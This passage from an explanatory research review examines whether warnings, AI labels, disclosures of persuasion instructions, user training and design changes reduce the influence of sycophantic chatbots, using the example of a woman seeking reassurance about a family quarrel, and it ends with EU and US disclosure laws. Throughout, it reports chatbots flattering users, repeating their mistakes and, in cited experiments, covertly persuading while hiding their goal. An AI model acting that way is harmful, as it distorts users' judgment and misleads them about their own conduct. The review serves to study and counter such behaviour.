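| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | not significant | not significant | not significant |
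| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The longer warning also lowered ratings of reply quality (−0.14). So the warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot, and the AI label had no measurable effect.

The paper offers mixed evidence for its title's suggestion that warnings leave the chatbot's influence unchanged. The warnings reduced people's sense of being right by almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity. Only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the warnings affected it more. The confidence intervals for feeling right run from −0.19 to +0.03 for the shorter warning and from −0.20 to +0.02 for the longer one, so either warning could have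 reduced that feeling by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, or not at all.

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 wouldn't matter, so they would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement of that size. Neither warning met this standard for how much people felt in the right. For willingness to repair, the longer warning met it, with an upper limit of 0.09, and the shorter one narrowly missed, with an upper limit of 0.17.

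The largest effect within these intervals, a fifth of a standard deviation, would still be small. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, that effect would be 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. By comparison, people in the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues felt about one point more in the right after agreement than after criticism.

It's also unclear how much influence there was for the warnings to remove. Every participant used the agreeable chatbot, with no neutral one for comparison, and people rated their own behaviour only after the chat. A warning can remove only the confidence that the chatbot added. If Ana was already 80% sure she was right when she opened the chatbot, and the warning led her to give its replies no weight, she would still be 80% sure afterwards. Some of the experiments with neutral chatbots suggest that an agreeable chatbot may add very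 little confidence.

### Why a warning might change so little

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that a warning affects people's deliberate judgement of the chatbot, but the chatbot influences them by making them feel understood and cared for. None of the banners weakened that feeling, as we would expect if this were right. But in the three-week experiment, people felt more understood by an agreeable chatbot than by a neutral one, yet didn't become significantly surer of their own perspective. So feeling understood may not be enough to make Ana surer that she was right.

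People may also think a general warning applies to somebody else. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Ana could agree that chatbots flatter people and still think hers had made a valid point. Similarly, some students in the debugging study knew about sycophancy but missed it in their own chat.

The remaining explanation is that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. The results show little sign of this, since people who saw a warning trusted the chatbot less and, if anything, felt slightly less in the right.

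People may also have believed the warning and still found the chatbot's arguments convincing. Ana can ignore the chatbot's judgment that her choice was understandable and still accept its point that an exhausted guest can spoil a dinner. A banner about the chatbot's tendency to agree gives her no reason to doubt that point, which can be true even if the chatbot is sycophantic.

The problem seems to extend beyond personal quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, which found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

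In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew about sycophancy did far better than the people in the banner experiment, but those simulated users reasoned perfectly. A banner apparently doesn't make people reason that way within eight turns, even though this chatbot took the user's side every time, which should have made its sycophancy unusually easy to detect.

### Flattery that people see through

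Praise from a computer can affect people even when they know it doesn't depend on their performance. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had 41 people do a task with a computer. Some believed its praise depended on how well they did, others knew it would praise them regardless, and a comparison group received plain feedback. The people who knew the praise was automatic still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the comparison group did. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

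The participants' ratings of their own performance matter most for Ana, because they concern what people believed about themselves. Praise that comes regardless of performance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't have changed those beliefs. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and automatic praise. But the praise seems to have affected people who had been told minutes earlier that it was empty, which is a reason to doubt that people have to forget this for the praise to affect them.

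Chan and Sengupta found something similar in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), which studied compliments from marketers who had an obvious motive to flatter. People corrected for the motive when they gave a considered opinion of the marketer, but their initial favourable reaction persisted and affected their later behaviour more than that opinion did.

If the same thing happens with chatbots, the fall in trust after the warning banners may exaggerate how much warnings would change people's habits. Participants who saw a warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, but this was a considered opinion, and the experiment didn't track whether they used it again. However, Chan and Sengupta studied how people felt about the flatterer, so their results don't explain why Ana would become more certain about the dinner, since that belief concerns her own conduct.

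Research on mimicry offers a closer comparison. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Bailenson and Yee had people in virtual reality listen to an animated figure argue for a policy. The figure either copied the listener's own head movements four seconds later or replayed those of a different participant. Listeners found the copying figure more persuasive and rated it more positively, though hardly any of them noticed the copying. In a 2008 follow-up, Bailenson and colleagues found that people who did notice tended to think worse of the figure.

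That suggests showing people the mirroring might put them off, whereas knowing about flattery doesn't. But the researchers couldn't control who noticed, and people already suspicious of a virtual figure may watch it more closely and so be more likely to notice. A copied nod also contains no opinion, so nobody could mistake it for independent support. If Ana realised that the chatbot had reused her phrase about a quiet night, she might find it a little creepy and still think the phrase was true.

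### Labels that only identify the source

The AI label in the banner experiment probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), provides good evidence of this. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, at least 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who had seen no label falsely remembered one.

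People's support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and by 12.6 points without it. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. People did notice the label, which appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner during it, and 97.8% of those who had seen it recalled it correctly.

But labels can also fail when they do tell people something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points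 on average, and the labels did not significantly change the size of that shift.

Gallegos and colleagues used single written messages, so readers could plausibly have thought a person wrote the unlabelled ones. Readers who learned that an AI had written the message gave it about as much weight as other readers did. This matches the authorship experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreement from a supposed person was no more influential than agreement from a supposed AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

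### Telling people about an intent to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a notice that did reduce persuasion. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to hide its goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

The chatbot was identical for everyone and had no information about which notice a person had seen. It ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade about them. After the longer notice, people silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they didn't become significantly angrier. They also stayed slightly longer than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't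 explain the smaller effect.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) report similar results in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they instructed a chatbot to change people's minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Before the chat, some participants read a short warning that models can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) but had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI.

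Warnings roughly halved persuasion in political experiments, but warnings about sycophancy had no reliable effect on what people believed about their own conflicts. This contrast looks larger in percentages than in absolute terms. In Orchinik and Rand's American studies, warnings reduced attitude change by about two points on the original 100-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. If attitudes varied by a similar amount in the American studies, two points is a little under 0.08 standard deviations. The sycophancy warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09.

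The two kinds of warning may therefore have had effects of similar size, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different scales. Orchinik and Rand could detect their effect because they measured each person's attitude before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues would have had a better chance of detecting a small effect if they had also asked people before the conversation how much they thought they were in the right.

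The notice that quoted the instructions had a clearly larger effect, about 0.25 standard deviations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it worked because people learned something new from it. They draw on research into persuasion knowledge, which is what people understand about attempts to influence them. Once people recognise such an attempt, they start looking for tricks and counterarguments. Seeing an order to hide the goal gives them a good reason to do this, which an AI label doesn't.

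The warning about sycophancy was also vaguer. It said that the chatbot "may" agree wrongly, although the researchers had instructed it to agree every time. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning was vague too. In one of their experiments, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning alone. These results also count against the idea that warnings about sycophancy fail just because they don't feel personally relevant.

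Whether the chatbot argues for or against the user's view may matter more. In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, except for people near the middle of the scale. Someone who distrusts such a chatbot can keep the opinion they came with. Ana's chatbot supports an opinion she already holds, or at least would like to hold. If she distrusts it, she is left with the guilt she was hoping to get rid of.

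Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned the chatbot's position regardless of participants' views, so their experiment could in principle test this. They found no evidence that the effect of the notice depended on participants' initial support for the policy. But the analysis they describe seems to concern anger and arguing back, not how much attitudes changed. To settle this, they would need to compare how much attitudes changed among people whose views the chatbot supported and among people whose views it opposed.

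Having an opponent could matter too. The notice exposed a campaign that stood to gain from persuading these participants. Nobody is trying to make Ana believe that cancelling was fine, so a notice about a plan to persuade her would be false. In the banner experiment, though, the researchers could have disclosed a real instruction by showing people the line that told the chatbot to treat their actions as justified. If this reduced their sense of being right much more than the general warning did, the warning's wording was probably to blame. If it didn't, people may find it harder to resist support than opposition.

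### Teaching people to ask differently

A longer lesson could work better than a banner, especially if it changes what people type. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after it.

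All participants watched a short video about AI that covered its tendency towards sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to watch for agreement and for their own bias, and received five tips for countering sycophancy, such as leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The task shows mirroring clearly because experts had already ranked the items. People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that weren't among the experts' choices. For each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking, the chatbot's advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average, so the people who most needed good advice got worse advice. The more of a person's mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse their final ranking was.

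After the sycophancy training, the chatbot was less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. The odds were about a quarter as high, although the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.73. But the chatbot repeated as many of the user's wrong items as before, and final rankings didn't improve significantly.

Part of the fall in exact copying may be due to chance, because the group given the extra training was copying more at the start. Both groups watched the video, so the comparison tests only the extra training and can't show whether awareness of sycophancy helps. The number of people was also fairly small.

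Still, the result suggests that advice may look more independent when it repeats a person's mistakes in a different order than when it copies them exactly, even though it is no better. If Ana learned to ask for a critical view, she might get a reply with two reservations and a more balanced tone. She would then have more reason to trust it than before, even though it would still be based on a story that left out the most important fact, that the dinner had been moved.

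Koyuturk and colleagues point out that models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, so this kind of repetition may have nothing to do with pleasing the user. Advice about flattery wouldn't address such repetition, but giving the model different text might. Ana could type her sister's version as fairly as she can and ask about that, or follow Dubois and colleagues and turn her own statement into a question.

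### Showing the answer to the opposite account

Software could make the comparison for her by showing two replies side by side, one to her message and one to a version of it that leaned the opposite way. If each reply agreed with the message it answered, she could see that the agreement meant little. This would show her the mirroring directly, without requiring her to understand language models.

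Researchers already use such pairs to measure sycophancy. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) add a hint to a question, such as "I'm certain" that the answer is A, and then reverse the hint. Let $P_+$ be how often the model gives a particular answer when the user hints at it, and $P_-$ how often it gives that answer when the user hints at the opposite. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

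$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P_+}{P_-}.$$

A model scores 0 if the user's hint doesn't affect its answers. On posts from r/AmITheAsshole, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52. Given the same facts, Claude blamed the poster roughly 1.3 times as often when the user hinted at blame as when the user hinted at innocence. For Mistral, the ratio was roughly 3.3.

Bhalla and Gligorić also used the idea to reduce sycophancy. They gave models ten worked examples. Before the final answer, each example gives the model's answer if the user had assumed the opposite and its answer if the user's assumption is ignored. On debatable yes/no questions, this brought the sycophancy score close to zero for most of the six models, though one version of Llama still scored 0.07 at a medium level of user certainty. Just telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made some of them more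 sycophantic.

One problem is that Claude Haiku already leaned slightly against the user's hints, and the procedure made it lean further. The models also had to give a one-word answer, which is much simpler than replying to someone who is upset. Bhalla and Gligorić tested only models, so they did not measure whether seeing the two answers changes a person's beliefs.

In Ana's case, the method would reverse the opinion she gives the chatbot but keep her account of what happened. A second reply might begin "It makes sense that you feel you let her down", and Ana would see that the chatbot could support either view. The chatbot could also invent her sister's side, but it would be guessing, and Ana could ring her sister instead.

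### Marking who contributed what

Another approach is to label each part of the text with its source. Zindulka and colleagues describe two systems that do this. HaLLMark records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, while IdeationWeb uses colours to distinguish human ideas from AI ideas on a kind of mind map. HaLLMark was designed with accountability, ownership and the rules writers have to follow in mind. A week later, people often misremembered whose idea it was, so such a record would clearly be useful.

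Marks like these could be misleading when someone wants reassurance, though. The software would correctly colour Ana's message as hers and the whole reply as the chatbot's, which could make her own view, repeated in the reply, look even more like a second opinion.

A useful display would have to connect the two texts. It might underline "your choice was understandable" and link it to her words about an exhausting week, with a note that no information came from her sister. This is harder to build because the software would need to work out which parts of her message changed the reply. It could do so by removing a sentence and generating the reply again, much as researchers do when they test what affects sycophancy. Even then, Ana might not look at the links.

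### Plainer wording, and questions before a verdict

The clearest evidence from real users concerns making the chatbot less human-like, and it isn't encouraging. In the style experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a neutral tone didn't significantly reduce the effect of agreement. Plainer wording may have other benefits, such as discouraging emotional dependence, but there's no good evidence so far that it makes people give less weight to a chatbot's agreement.

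Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could include several perspectives or behave more like interviewers, asking questions that help people think before offering any validation. In Ana's case, questions have a clear advantage over a banner, which can only lead her to trust a poorly informed reply less. If the chatbot asked what her sister had done to arrange the evening, Ana would probably have to mention the change of date, and the next reply could take it into account.

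Some small studies have tested related designs on people. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, withheld any challenge, or stayed neutral. The sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions but less open-minded. People found those conversations supportive but unproductive. The neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking.

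Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a larger experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed one of their own relationship problems with a chatbot. People whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth than those whose chatbot validated them, but they enjoyed the conversation less and were less keen to use the chatbot again. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

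Longer messages are a promising sign, since a person who writes more may reveal more. But people can write at length to defend themselves, and Lee doesn't report whether anyone changed their mind about who was to blame. A chatbot that challenges people is also not quite the same as one that asks questions before taking a side, since Ana might answer an open question honestly but argue with a challenge.

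The table shows where each design has been tried so far.

| Design | Evidence from users | Evidence from models only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the opposite account | None yet for a side-by-side display | Considering the opposite brought sycophancy near zero in most models (Bhalla and Gligorić) |
| Marks for who contributed what | Systems exist for writing and brainstorming, but not as a test of reassurance | None |
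| Less human-like wording | No significant effect on the influence of agreement (Cheng and colleagues) | None |
| Neutral or challenging replies | More open-minded or more detailed thinking (Ryu and colleagues; Hall and Hart) | None |
| Statement rewritten as a question | None yet | Less sycophancy (Dubois and colleagues) |

Simple instructions to the model have also had mixed results. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But a similar instruction made some models in the SWAY tests more sycophantic. A company should probably test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

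### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The law doesn't prescribe a particular label, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a more prominent one than many companies are likely to choose.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their human-like responses and their ability to sustain a relationship with the user. Operators must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that they are interacting with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take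 a break.

A New York law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that the user isn't communicating with a human. Another New York bill, S9051B, from the 2025–2026 session, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this bill and SB 243 as examples of lawmakers' interest in warning labels. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* mentions two federal bills from 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, which Congress didn't pass.

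The EU rule and the two state laws in force therefore mainly address whether people know they are talking to a machine. That can be worthwhile in itself, since a lonely teenager shouldn't have to guess whether a companion is a person. But in the experiments, this information did the least to reduce a chatbot's influence. None of the three laws requires a notice that a chatbot tends to take the user's side or that it has been given only one account.

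Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that lawmakers could borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require each advertisement to name its sponsor and explain how any personal data was used to target it. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to disclose the purpose and instructions behind a persuasive conversation. They add that regulators would need to be able to check these disclosures, because companies might not be honest in them.

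A rule about disclosing a chatbot's instructions would help Ana only if somebody had instructed hers to agree with her. If it agreed because of its training or the way she told the story, there might be no such instruction to disclose. The company also wouldn't have to show her a notice under California's test for adults, because she knows she is using an AI.
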